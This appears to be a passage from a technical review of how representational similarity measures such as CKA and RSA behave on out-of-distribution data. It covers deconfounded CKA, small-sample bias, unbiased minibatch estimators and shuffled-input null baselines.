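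The language model analysis used six-word sentences. The best predictor of agreement was how probable GPT-2 XL, an older language model, rated a sentence, with a partial correlation of 0.19 after controlling for the sentence's other properties. For people's ratings of how common a sentence is, the partial correlation was only about 0.04. Predictability may therefore matter more than frequency, although a partial correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the remaining variation. Bangachev and colleagues used isolated words, which have no context to make them more or less predictable.

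In an appendix, Saha and colleagues tested how the scores of images in one category, such as birds, depend on the data used to fit the rotations. Fitting on that category alone gave nearly the same ranking of images as fitting on many categories. But when they left the category out of the fitting data, the scores were largely uncorrelated with those obtained when it was included. They conclude that the method doesn't generalise reliably to strongly out-of-distribution inputs.

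This failure can occur even when the models' representations of birds match up to a rotation or reflection. Suppose two models have identical three-coordinate representations, except that the third coordinate has the opposite sign in one model. If the fitting images vary only in the first two coordinates, the procedure has no information about the third and may or may not reverse its sign. If birds lie along the third coordinate, the cosine similarity between the two models' aligned bird representations will be 1 or −1 depending on that arbitrary choice. Real fitting data probably vary slightly in every direction, but the rotation will still be poorly determined in directions with little variation.

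CKA avoids this problem because it doesn't fit a rotation on one dataset and apply it to another. Computing CKA or the pointwise score of Kolling and colleagues on the birds alone would help show whether the models represent birds differently or only the fitted rotations are wrong.

Saha and colleagues also applied rotations fitted on ImageNet to THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 kinds of objects. They found no significant relationship between how much the models agreed on an image and how easily people remember, name or recognise it. The limitation may affect this result too, because THINGS probably includes objects with no close counterpart in ImageNet, and unreliable agreement scores for those objects could hide a real relationship.

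### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis on other data

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. They expect this even among models with different architectures and training data, or when one model processes images and another text. Ciernik and colleagues designed their study partly to test whether this convergence could be an artefact of the datasets researchers usually choose. They conclude that whether the hypothesis holds depends on the dataset, citing the many pairs of models that are accurate on ImageNet but have dissimilar representations of it.

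The main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis comes from neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes later work in which the trend largely disappears after correcting for model size and layer choice.

Neighbour overlap depends on the number of inputs as well as their content. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) measured it between vision and language models on collections of image-caption pairs, ranging from 1,024 pairs to about a million. The overlap dropped as the collection grew when the number of neighbours was small and fixed, but stayed level when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection.

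Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 inputs but only the nearest 0.001% of a million. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) therefore attributes the drop at least partly to a fixed number of neighbours covering shorter distances in a larger collection. Two models may both place dog photographs near each other but differ in which of a thousand dog photographs they place closest to a given one. Researchers comparing familiar and unfamiliar data could mistake this effect for an effect of distribution shift if one set is larger or has more near-duplicates.

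Measured similarity also depends on the content of the probe data. Some researchers have questioned whether the trend towards convergence continues in newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it does, provided the captions are clean and informative enough. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) found that selecting images by how closely vision models agree on them changed how well vision models aligned with language models. The choice of images can therefore strengthen or weaken the evidence for convergence, even when the models are the same.

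The most direct test of the hypothesis on unfamiliar images is an informal replication with ImageNet-O, a dataset of photographs of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 confidently assigns them to one of those classes. For a range of image classifiers, the replication compared the correlations between alignment scores on ImageNet and on ImageNet-O. The correlations remained strong on ImageNet-O but were much lower on randomly generated images.

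The result is evidence that the similarity between models isn't limited to the classes they were trained on. The random images are a useful control because the results on them suggest that large models don't produce the same pattern on just any input. But the published summary doesn't explain how to compute the correlations or how strongly they support the hypothesis. A correlation can also stay high when the level of similarity falls, so the result doesn't show that models are as similar on ImageNet-O as on ImageNet.

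ImageNet-O is also a fairly mild shift. Its images come from the larger ImageNet-21k collection, so they are photographs from the same kind of source as the training data, much as CIFAR-100 images are for a CIFAR-10 network. Models trained on ImageNet-21k may have seen some of them. The experiment includes no inputs between photographs of new objects and random pixels, such as the medical images on which Ciernik and colleagues found low consistency.

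### What is out of distribution for a model trained on the web?

The training distribution of a CIFAR-10 network is well defined, because anyone can inspect its 50,000 training images. Many models in recent comparisons learned from hundreds of millions of images or trillions of words, mostly from the web. Their developers often don't publish the data, and even when they do, it is hard to search a collection that large for everything that resembles a given input. The web also contains drawings, X-rays, and satellite and microscope images, so a dataset clearly new to a CIFAR-10 network may only be uncommon for one of these models.

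One solution is to define novelty by meaning. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) treats a concept as out of distribution if it isn't an ImageNet class. Its examples are microscope images and rangoli, decorative patterns made on the ground in India. The activations varied more within each of these concepts than within familiar classes, and the models assigned the images to many unrelated ImageNet labels. But the models may well have seen similar colours and shapes in training, so images of a new concept aren't necessarily new in appearance.

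This definition also needs a fixed list of classes. An image-text model has no such list, because its training captions can mention anything, including rangoli.

Comparing models is also difficult because the same dataset can be familiar to one model and new to another, as in Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. The 64 models that Ciernik and colleagues compared were trained on many different datasets, and some were trained on ImageNet-1k itself. Their study therefore measures how well similarities carry over from one dataset to another, which is not quite the same as how well they carry over from familiar to unfamiliar data.

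Word frequency measures how familiar an input is likely to be, so it doesn't require a sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Images have no measure this simple, since two photographs of the same object are almost never identical. A cleaner test would be to train several vision models on a known collection, vary how often each category appears, and measure the models' agreement on new images from every category, including categories absent from training. This is practical for small models, but the result might not apply to models trained on web data.

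## How much of the measured similarity comes from the inputs themselves?

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, language models with random weights had higher CKA scores with each other than trained models did. Random networks have learned nothing, so their similarity must have another source, and the inputs are an obvious candidate. If two photographs have similar pixels, almost any network will give them similar representations, at least in its early layers. Two networks can therefore represent the same inputs as similar without having learned the same thing.

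Two layers can measure as similar because they receive the same inputs, even if their weights are random. Suppose a layer multiplies each input x by a matrix W of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. The expected inner product of two outputs, (Wx) · (Wx′), then equals x · x′. In a wide layer the actual value is usually close to the expected one, so the layer's table of inner products nearly matches the table for the raw inputs. Another wide layer with different random weights has nearly the same table. Linear CKA compares these tables, so it is close to 1 even though no neuron in one layer corresponds to any neuron in the other.

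Cui, Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), using a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They made two random networks from it by adding large random numbers to every weight. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should share most of their low-level features.

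Using only twenty images may also have raised the scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that raw similarity scores can be biased when there are few inputs and many neurons, which is a separate problem from similarity between the inputs.

### How a new dataset changes the score

To see how changing the probe data affects CKA, suppose we compare a layer from each of two networks, with each layer's centred similarity table scaled to norm 1. In each table, a share s of the squared norm comes from similarities between the raw inputs, and a share l comes from something both networks have learned. If the remainders of the two tables are unrelated, the CKA between the layers is s + l.

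In the following table, the related networks share half of whatever doesn't come from the inputs, and the unrelated networks share none of it.

| Share from the inputs (s) | CKA of related networks | CKA of unrelated networks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The unrelated networks score higher on the first dataset than the related networks do on the second. If a shift lowers s from 60% to 10%, the CKA of the related networks falls by 0.25, though they still share half of what they add to the inputs. A shift can also raise s, for example by mixing very dark and very bright images, which nearly every network will tell apart.

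### Subtracting the input similarities

Cui and colleagues correct for this with a regression, and call the result deconfounded CKA. For two layers, it works as follows:

1. Centre each representation, scale it to norm 1 and compute its table of inner products, K.
2. Compute the same kind of table, K₀, for the raw inputs. For images, this uses the pixel values.
3. For each layer, find the number α that brings αK₀ as close as possible to K. Least squares gives α = ⟨K₀, K⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩, where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds up the products.
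4. Subtract αK₀ from K.
5. The remainder can have negative eigenvalues, which a table of inner products can't have. Set them to zero.
6. Compute CKA from the two corrected tables.

If we ignore the fifth step, the subtraction in the calculation above turns s + l into l / (1 − s). This is 0.5 for the related networks and 0 for the unrelated ones, whichever dataset we use. In the demonstration with 20 images, the correction lowered the score of the random networks from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the trained networks from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained networks now score higher, as expected.

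A version for RSA uses distances instead of inner products and skips the fifth step. Both corrected scores keep the invariances of the originals.

The method assumes that the input similarities enter each layer's table as a simple additive term. Cui and colleagues tested this in an earlier version of the paper by adding squares and higher powers of the input similarities to the regression. The fit improved slightly in the deepest layers and hardly at all elsewhere. They also compared layers across five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. With both ordinary and deconfounded CKA, each layer was most similar to the layer at the same position in another network. The correction therefore preserves the correspondence between layers that makes CKA useful on familiar data.

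In the network with two coordinates, the first layer passes on shape and brightness unchanged, so its table equals K₀ and the correction leaves nothing. The deconfounded CKA between this layer and any other is therefore undefined. The second layer divides brightness by ten. On the balanced images, its table has a strength of 1 for shape and 0.01 for brightness, so α = 0.505 and the subtraction leaves 0.495 for shape and −0.495 for brightness. The fifth step deletes the negative value, so only shape remains.

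Real first layers don't copy their inputs exactly, but the closer a layer comes to doing so, the more its corrected score depends on the small remainder left after the correction, which may be mostly noise.

### Does the correction help?

Cui and colleagues ran several tests where they had some expectation of the right answer. The first two rows below give the share of cases where the score met that expectation, and the other rows give rank correlations.

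| Test | CKA | Deconfounded CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Telling trained pairs from random pairs | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Ranking noisier copies of a network across 19 corruptions | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Matching the similarity of image domains | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Matching the similarity of languages | −0.23 | 0.72 |
| Matching accuracy on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 |

The first test paired an ImageNet network with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and checked whether these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the third and fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs did with deconfounded CKA, and none did with ordinary CKA. In the last four blocks, none did with either measure, perhaps because the two datasets have different classes and the late layers really do differ.

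The size of the gain depends on how the random networks are made. The 0.24 comes from networks with very large random weights. When Cui and colleagues instead shuffled the trained weights, which keeps their overall distribution, ordinary CKA identified 0.41 of the trained pairs and deconfounded CKA identified 0.51.

For the second test, Cui and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the weights of one network. A noisier copy should be less similar to the original on any images, so a good score should rank the copies correctly across all 19 kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The correction raised the success rate from 0.18 to 0.29 on these images, and from 0.65 to 0.80 on different samples of images from a single domain. The paper describes the second improvement as smaller, which is true in relative terms but not in absolute terms.

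In the language test, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on 100 languages, to judge sentence similarity in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They expected a copy to move further from the original model the more its language differed from English, and they measured that difference by how easily a classifier could tell the languages apart. Ordinary CKA gave the Russian copy a high similarity to the original because both models were processing the same Russian sentences. Corrected CKA gave it a low similarity.

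Four languages are very few for a rank correlation, even with ten repetitions of the fine-tuning. The expectation is also questionable, because XLM-RoBERTa had already learned Russian in pretraining and may not have needed to change much.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

The last test bears most directly on distribution shift. Cui and colleagues repeated Ding and colleagues' corruption test, which correlates dissimilarity on clean images with differences in accuracy on corrupted ones. They used 50 ResNet-18 networks and CIFAR-10-C, which has 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

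Deconfounded CKA did slightly better at every level, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.139 to 0.145. The improvement may well be real, since the standard errors are about 0.002, but it has little practical value. Even with the correction, similarity on clean images is a very weak predictor of robustness to corruption, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ranks.

The gain was largest for contrast changes (15%) and smallest for zoom blur (1%). These gains are relative, so a 15% improvement on a correlation of 0.14 adds only about 0.02. Cui and colleagues suggest that the correction helps most when the shifted images differ most from the originals. They support this with the mean pixel distance between pairs of images, which is 659 for clean images, 514 for zoom blur and only 35 for altered contrast.

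This explanation is doubtful because the similarity scores come from clean images only, so the pixel structure that the regression removes is the same for all 19 corruptions. Mean distance is also a poor guide to that structure, since shrinking all pixel differences by the same factor would reduce the distances without affecting CKA.

### Features that occur together in one image

Subtracting pixel similarities doesn't help if two networks use different features that tend to appear in the same images. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of one network with a neuron that detects cat ears and another with a neuron that detects cat tails. Ears and tails usually appear together, so CKA between the two networks is high.

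Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, separate such features by changing the images with a technique called image inversion. They pick a target image, such as a cat, and a seed image from another class, such as a toucan. They then adjust the toucan's pixels step by step until the image produces almost the same activations as the cat in the layer before network A's output. If A responds only to tails, the result should be a toucan with a cat's tail, because adding ears would not bring A's activations closer to those for the cat. Repeating this for many pairs gives a dataset that contains only the features A uses, and comparing A with network B on this dataset shows whether B uses them too.

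Nine architectures trained on ImageNet had an average pairwise CKA of 0.67 on ordinary images and a much lower average on inverted ones. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed nearly the same method and found that agreement on inverted inputs usually falls towards the later layers.

Inverted images are a strong distribution shift designed around a single network. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) shows examples from ordinary networks that look almost exactly like the seed image. Network A responds to such an image as if it were a cat, while a person still sees a toucan. If network B, like the person, responds to it as a toucan, CKA between the two networks will be low. This is good evidence that B ignores the tiny patterns that changed A's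 response, but weaker evidence about whether the two networks use the same visible features in ordinary photographs.

The results change with adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool by training it on images altered to mislead it. Inverted images from these robust networks contain recognisable parts of the target, such as the fins of a fish. Jones and colleagues found that networks with different architectures became more similar as their robustness increased, and proposed that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations.

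Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested this with four similarity measures and three training datasets. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness for all three datasets. On ordinary images, it clearly rose for networks trained on the full ImageNet-1k, but only one of the four measures showed a significant correlation for networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on 100 ImageNet classes. The networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less often as robustness increased. Conclusions about universal representations therefore depend on both the training data and the probe data, while the choice of measure mattered less here.

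### Confounds that make different systems look alike

A confound in the images can produce a high similarity score even when two networks use completely different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). When the score for the same two systems changes with the test stimuli, they call it the modulation effect.

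They demonstrated both using VGG-16 networks and CIFAR-10 images. They trained one network on the ordinary images and the others on images with a single coloured pixel added at a position that revealed the image's class. The networks trained with the pixel learned to rely on it alone, classifying images perfectly when it was present and little better than chance when it was absent. The ordinary network ignored the pixel.

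The positions of the pixel determined the RSA score. In one version of the training images, classes that the ordinary network represented as similar had their pixels close together. On images with the pixel, a network trained on this version scored almost as high with the ordinary network as two ordinary networks do with each other. Scores were much lower when the pixel positions didn't match the ordinary network's distances between classes. All the networks that relied on the pixel had low scores on test images without it, which shows that the high score came from a confound.

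Comparisons with brains can mislead in the same way. Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from macaque visual cortex, and a network that relied on a small patch matched the recordings as well as a normally trained network did. They used the recordings to choose the patch positions, so the experiment shows only that such a match is possible.

For human recordings, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels according to the hierarchy of categories instead. Pixels for animate things were closer to each other than to pixels for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to pixels for bodies. This was enough to match the score of a normal network. Many real features probably follow such a hierarchy, since dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane. But the researchers don't show that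 confounds of this kind produced any published result.

Regressing out pixel similarities would probably not detect the single pixel, because changing one of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels barely alters the table K₀. The researchers note more generally that confound regression requires knowing the confound, which is seldom possible with natural images and complex networks.

### Dogs without cars

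Networks can also have similar representations because they have all learned the same coarse categories. This similarity comes from training rather than from the raw pixels, but it can hide differences in how the networks represent individual images. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that CKA on images from many categories mostly measures the networks' shared ability to do the task.

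Each image's activations equal the mean for its class plus a deviation from that mean. If the probe data include dogs, cars and furniture, the class means lie far apart and supply most of the variance, so they dominate CKA. If all images belong to one class, as in the earlier set of frogs, centring removes their shared mean and leaves only the deviations.

The argument grew out of a challenge at the Re-Align (2026) workshop. One of its tasks was to select 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models had the lowest possible average CKA. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the winning entry, which drew only on 6,250 ImageNet images of 118 dog breeds and seven related wild species. The entrants searched these for the 1,000 images with the lowest CKA among 25 of the models, swapping images in and out hundreds of thousands of times. The final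 set had an average CKA of about 0.45 over all the challenge's models.

That value is for the dogs on which models disagree most, and a random set of 1,000 dogs would probably score higher. Comparing the two scores would show how much of the disagreement comes from using only dogs and how much from the search. *Dogs aren't Cars* also overstates its case when it says that using dog breeds removes the categorical signal entirely. ImageNet treats each breed as a separate class, so classifiers trained on it have learned to tell breeds apart, and differences between breeds can still contribute to CKA.

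Narrow datasets don't always reveal disagreement either, as Ciernik and colleagues found with photographs of flowers. The search for difficult images may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, but they also used different models.

Another task in the challenge was to find the 20 models with the most similar representations. The best entry consisted of small convolutional networks, although recent work had suggested vision transformers. *Dogs aren't Cars* attributes this to "capacity-forced convergence", meaning that small models lack the capacity for distinctive representations and learn only what the task requires. This is plausible but untested. Another possible explanation is that small networks' representations stay closer to the pixel similarities of their inputs. Comparing the networks' ordinary and deconfounded CKA would help distinguish the two explanations.

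### Which vowels to compare

For spoken vowels, researchers know in advance what structure a representation should recover. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, place every vowel on a plane. Khaous and Wisniewski used the distances between vowels on this plane as a reference for 27 representations in 15 languages, including pretrained speech models, simple unlearned spectral features, and networks with random weights. For each representation, they averaged all recordings of a vowel into a single row and computed the RSA score with the reference.

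One study found that pretrained models recover the vowel plane better than spectral features do, by 0.0545. To test how far this advantage depends on the choice of vowels, the researchers drew 500 random subsets of the 28 English vowel categories at each of six sizes. The number of categories had no measurable effect. But the advantages measured on two random sets of five categories differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the original 0.0545. Restricting the draws to sets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages removed only a fifth of this variation.

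The number of vowel categories also affects the score. Merging the 28 categories into 12 raised the average score by 0.077, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 and the six strongest only 0.03. Coarse categories therefore make weak models look better than they are, much as images of dogs and cars make vision models look more alike.

The ranking of the representations was more stable than the differences between them. The table gives the average rank correlation between two random sets of English vowels. For comparison, one row shows the agreement between RSA and Procrustes on the same vowels. The last column leaves out the untrained controls, which are easy to rank below the rest.

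| What changes | All 27 representations | 16 trained models and spectral features |
|---|---|---|
| Vowels, sets of 20 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Vowels, sets of 14 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Similarity measure | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Vowels, sets of 5 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

With sets of 14 or more vowels, changing the vowels changed the ranking less than changing the measure did. This resembles the similarity consistency that Ciernik and colleagues found for vision models. Some of the stability comes from overlap, because two random sets of 14 out of 28 vowel categories have seven in common on average, and two sets of 20 have about 14. Sets of five share only about one, and a rank correlation based on their ten pairs of vowels is very coarse. Spanish, Mandarin and Polish have inventories of about this size, so the unstable case can arise in practice.

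These results concern vowels, and only English had enough categories for the main test. The method also averages many recordings into each row, whereas most maps of image classifiers have one row per image. The exact numbers therefore don't apply to such maps, but researchers using image datasets similarly choose which categories to include.

### Should we remove input structure at all?

The inputs can also make equivalent networks look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four neurons that encode a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. If all four preferences are rotated by 45 degrees, a suitably adjusted readout recovers every direction just as well. Yet the similarity between the responses to two perpendicular directions, measured by their inner product, rises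 from 0 to 0.5. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth say that this may be "either a bug or a feature", and which it is depends on the purpose of the comparison.

Cui and colleagues correct CKA so that the score reflects what a network computes and depends as little as possible on the dataset. This makes sense when comparing scores from different domains, where the contribution of the inputs differs. For networks trained and tested on one dataset, they consider ordinary CKA meaningful and expect the corrected version to lead to similar conclusions. They also accept that researchers should keep the input structure in some neuroscience studies.

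A stronger objection to removing the inputs' similarity structure is that the inputs affect a layer only through the network's weights, so how much of that structure survives is a property of the network. One network may preserve differences in brightness while another suppresses them. The coefficient α partly captures this difference, but the method subtracts αK₀ and then discards α. In the toy network, the correction removed all the similarity structure of a layer that faithfully passed on its input, even though another layer may depend on that information.

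The disagreement is partly about what a representation is. Dujmović and colleagues distinguish two views from the philosophy of mind. In the first, a representation gets its content from what it responds to in the world, so a network that reads a pixel and one that recognises a cat have different representations even if their distance tables match. In the second, only the relations between internal states matter, so networks with matching tables have the same representations. Someone who holds the second view has no reason to subtract the input similarities, because it doesn't matter where the relations came from. But they must still accept that the tables can match on one set of stimuli and differ on another.

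Under distribution shift, deconfounded CKA may remove the structure that a researcher wants to study. Suppose a corruption darkens half of the test images, and two networks both group the dark images together regardless of the objects in them. Ordinary CKA will be high partly because of this shared grouping. Deconfounded CKA will remove much of it as input structure, even though it is a weakness of both networks and a likely cause of their errors on those images.

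## How should models be compared on out-of-distribution data?

Most choices in a comparison on shifted data, including whether to remove input structure, depend on what the researcher wants to know. A sound procedure therefore starts by stating the claim to be tested. The steps below combine lessons from separate studies and are not an established protocol.

1. State the claim and the inputs it concerns. "Networks A and B have similar late layers" is not testable until it names a population of images, such as clean photographs or photographs taken in fog.
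2. Make the same comparison on in-distribution data and on several shifts of increasing strength, with the same layers, preprocessing and number of inputs. A score of 0.6 on foggy images means little without the score on clear ones. A single shift also can't show whether similarity declines steadily or collapses at some point.
3. Repeat the comparison without the inputs that have the largest activations, because in the removal experiments a few images produced a whole block. As a control, remove the same number of random inputs. Report the scores with and without the extreme inputs, since those inputs may be the ones that matter in practice.
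4. Report the level of the scores and the ranking of model pairs separately. The level needs a reference, such as the score between two training runs of the same network.
5. Check the result against behaviour, because similarity measures predicted accuracy on shifted data poorly in most tests.

### Why small samples make wide layers look alike

Each diagonal entry of the similarity matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ is the similarity of an input to itself. In a wide layer, these entries are usually much larger than the others, so the two matrices resemble each other even if the networks have nothing in common. The effect fades as the number of inputs n grows, because each matrix has n diagonal entries but n² − n others.

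*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* derives part of this bias for two unrelated layers, each with d independent neurons of equal variance. The numerator of CKA, written with covariances, is expected to be d²/(n − 1) instead of 0. For Gaussian activations, the denominator is about d(n + d)/(n − 1), so the expected chance score is about d/(n + d). Neurons in a real layer are correlated, so the effective dimension D (the participation ratio in Davari and colleagues' formula) roughly replaces d.

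| Number of inputs | Chance score, D = 10 | Chance score, D = 100 | Chance score, D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Partly similar networks also get inflated scores. The same paper proves that, for a fixed number of inputs, the CKA of two partly related Gaussian layers approaches 1 as the layers get wider, even if the true value is 0.25.

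A distribution shift can change the bias because D depends on the probe data. For example, noise can spread the variance over more directions. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to language model representations raised ordinary CKA, although noise creates no genuine agreement. Bias-corrected CKA did not rise. Someone using ordinary CKA on a few noisy images could therefore wrongly conclude that noise makes two networks more alike.

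### The unbiased minibatch estimator

The correction leaves out the self-similarities. Nguyen and colleagues needed it because they could not keep every layer's activations for a whole test set in memory. They processed the images in small batches, where the bias is largest. For a batch of n inputs, let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and let K̃ and L̃ be the same tables with zeros on the diagonal. The unbiased estimate of the numerator is

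H(K, L) = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2) ] / ( n(n − 3) )

where 1 is a column of n ones. The first term, tr(K̃L̃), adds up the entry-by-entry products of the two tables, and the other two terms do the centring. The name for this quantity is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Over many batches,

CKA = mean H(K, L) / √( mean H(K, K) · mean H(L, L) )

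The researcher averages each of the three quantities over all batches before dividing. Averaging a separate CKA score from each batch would give a different result. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 256 images and went through the test set ten times. They proved that the estimate converges to the value for the whole dataset.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same kind of correction to brain recordings, where a region may have only about a hundred measured points. But the correction accounts only for the sampling of inputs. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the denominator remains biased if the neurons are also a sample from a larger population. Researchers studying artificial networks can usually avoid this problem by recording every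 neuron in the layer.

### How many inputs are enough?

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues recomputed similarity scores as they increased the number of ImageNet images from 1 to 40 per class. Linear CKA stabilized at 10 images per class, or 10,000 images. CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which depends on small distances, needed 30,000. They then drew 500 random subsets of these sizes for six models, and linear CKA remained stable.

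Gondhalekar and colleagues used only 50 simulated maps of the universe and report that their results stay the same with as few as about 16 to 32. The two claims need such different numbers of inputs partly because a few dozen maps may be enough to see whether a large block is present, while ranking 2,016 pairs of models requires much more precise scores.

Precision also depends on the data. *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that, when inputs are paired at random, bias-corrected CKA averages 0 with a standard deviation of √(2 / (n(n − 3))), which is 0.05 for 32 inputs and 0.0001 for 10,000. For related layers, the error also depends on how the activations vary. Small samples are especially likely to miss rare inputs. If 1% of images are dominant datapoints, a random sample of 32 has a 72% chance of containing none, and the similarity map from that sample could lack a block that the full dataset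 would show.

So neither number may hold for a new dataset. Ciernik and colleagues used at most 10,000 images per dataset for linear CKA, but they based this limit on tests with ImageNet alone. It is safer to double the sample on each dataset until the scores change by much less than the difference of interest.

### Error bounds from Centered Kernel Distance

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, offer a more general answer for a relative of CKA. Centered Kernel Distance (CKD) uses the same three quantities but subtracts instead of dividing:

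CKD² = H(K, K) + H(L, L) − 2H(K, L)

Each table is first divided by its number of neurons. Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator, even if its parts do. CKD² has one, provided the calculation leaves out every comparison of an input or a neuron with itself. With n inputs and with p₁ and p₂ neurons sampled from the two networks, its variance satisfies

variance < C · ( CKD² · ε + ε² ), where ε = 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂

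The dimension of the input space does not appear in this rate. High-dimensional images therefore don't require exponentially more samples, as they would if the aim were to learn how each neuron responds to every possible image. The first term also shrinks as the representations become more similar.

For two layers with 500 sampled neurons each, ε is 0.014 with 100 inputs, 0.005 with 1,000 and 0.0041 with 10,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 inputs reduces ε only slightly, and Xiong and colleagues recommend using about as many inputs as neurons. This advice assumes that the neurons are a random sample. If a researcher records every neuron and makes a claim only about those two networks, the neurons add no sampling error and more inputs continue to help.

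Xiong and colleagues also tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The variance fell at a similar rate on ImageNet images and on out-of-distribution images from a collection used in monkey experiments. But the factor C grows with the fourth moment of the activations, so a dataset that causes extreme activations may need many more inputs to reach the same precision.

The bound doesn't give a numerical margin of error, because it contains a constant whose value the researchers did not try to determine. They recommend bootstrapping, which means recomputing the distance many times on inputs and neurons drawn at random with replacement. Bootstrapping is unreliable when the true distance is close to zero. Drawing with replacement also duplicates inputs, which reintroduces about as many self-comparisons as the estimator removed, so the spread of the results is more useful than their average.

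CKD can't simply replace CKA, because a corruption that halves all of one network's activations changes CKD but not CKA. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that CKD is better, and they have no comparable analysis for CKA.

### A baseline from shuffled inputs

A researcher can also measure the chance score directly. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* does this by shuffling the rows of one representation, so that one network's activations for a frog might be paired with the other's activations for a ship. Each network's activations stay the same, but any match between them on particular images is now due to chance. Repeating the shuffle gives a null distribution, the range of scores to expect if the two representations were unrelated.

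The paper recommends at least 200 shuffles. With 200, the researcher sorts the shuffled scores together with the real one. For a 5% significance level, the 191st of these 201 values, counting from the lowest, is the threshold τ. The calibrated version of the real score s is

max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

It is 0 if the real score s doesn't exceed the threshold and 1 if the representations match perfectly. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / 201.

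Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match. Two networks with 50 layers each have 2,500 pairs of layers, and the highest of 2,500 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best still gives inflated scores, so the null distribution must include the selection. For each shuffle, the researcher reorders the inputs in the same way for all layers of one network, recomputes all 2,500 scores and keeps the maximum. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* explains that using the same order for all layers preserves the relationships between layers within each network and breaks only those between networks.

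Calibrating similarity scores can change the conclusions drawn from them. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

*From Plato to Aristotle* objects that calibrating the maximum may remove a real trend in CKA. Suppose the best pair of layers scores 0.50 with a chance score of 0.10, while a wider pair scores 0.45 with a chance score of 0.40. The wider pair raises the threshold for the maximum to near 0.40, so the calibrated score is about 0.17. Calibrating the best pair alone would give 0.44.

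In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the trend also disappeared for bias-corrected CKA, with the correlation falling from 0.65 to −0.01. Chance scores for this version have the same mean and variance for every pair of layers, so unequal average baselines can't be the whole explanation.

### Why each dataset needs its own null

The same raw score can mean different things on different datasets. A CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.56 after calibration if the threshold is 0.10, but only 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50. The threshold depends on the number of inputs and on how the activations vary, and a shift can change both. A threshold computed from clean images could therefore make chance agreement on noisy images look real.

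Bias correction removes much, but not all, of this dependence. Dominant datapoints skew the null distribution, because most shuffles separate the two networks' extreme inputs and a few pair them. The maximum over layers also depends on how similar each network's layers are to one another, which varies with the data.

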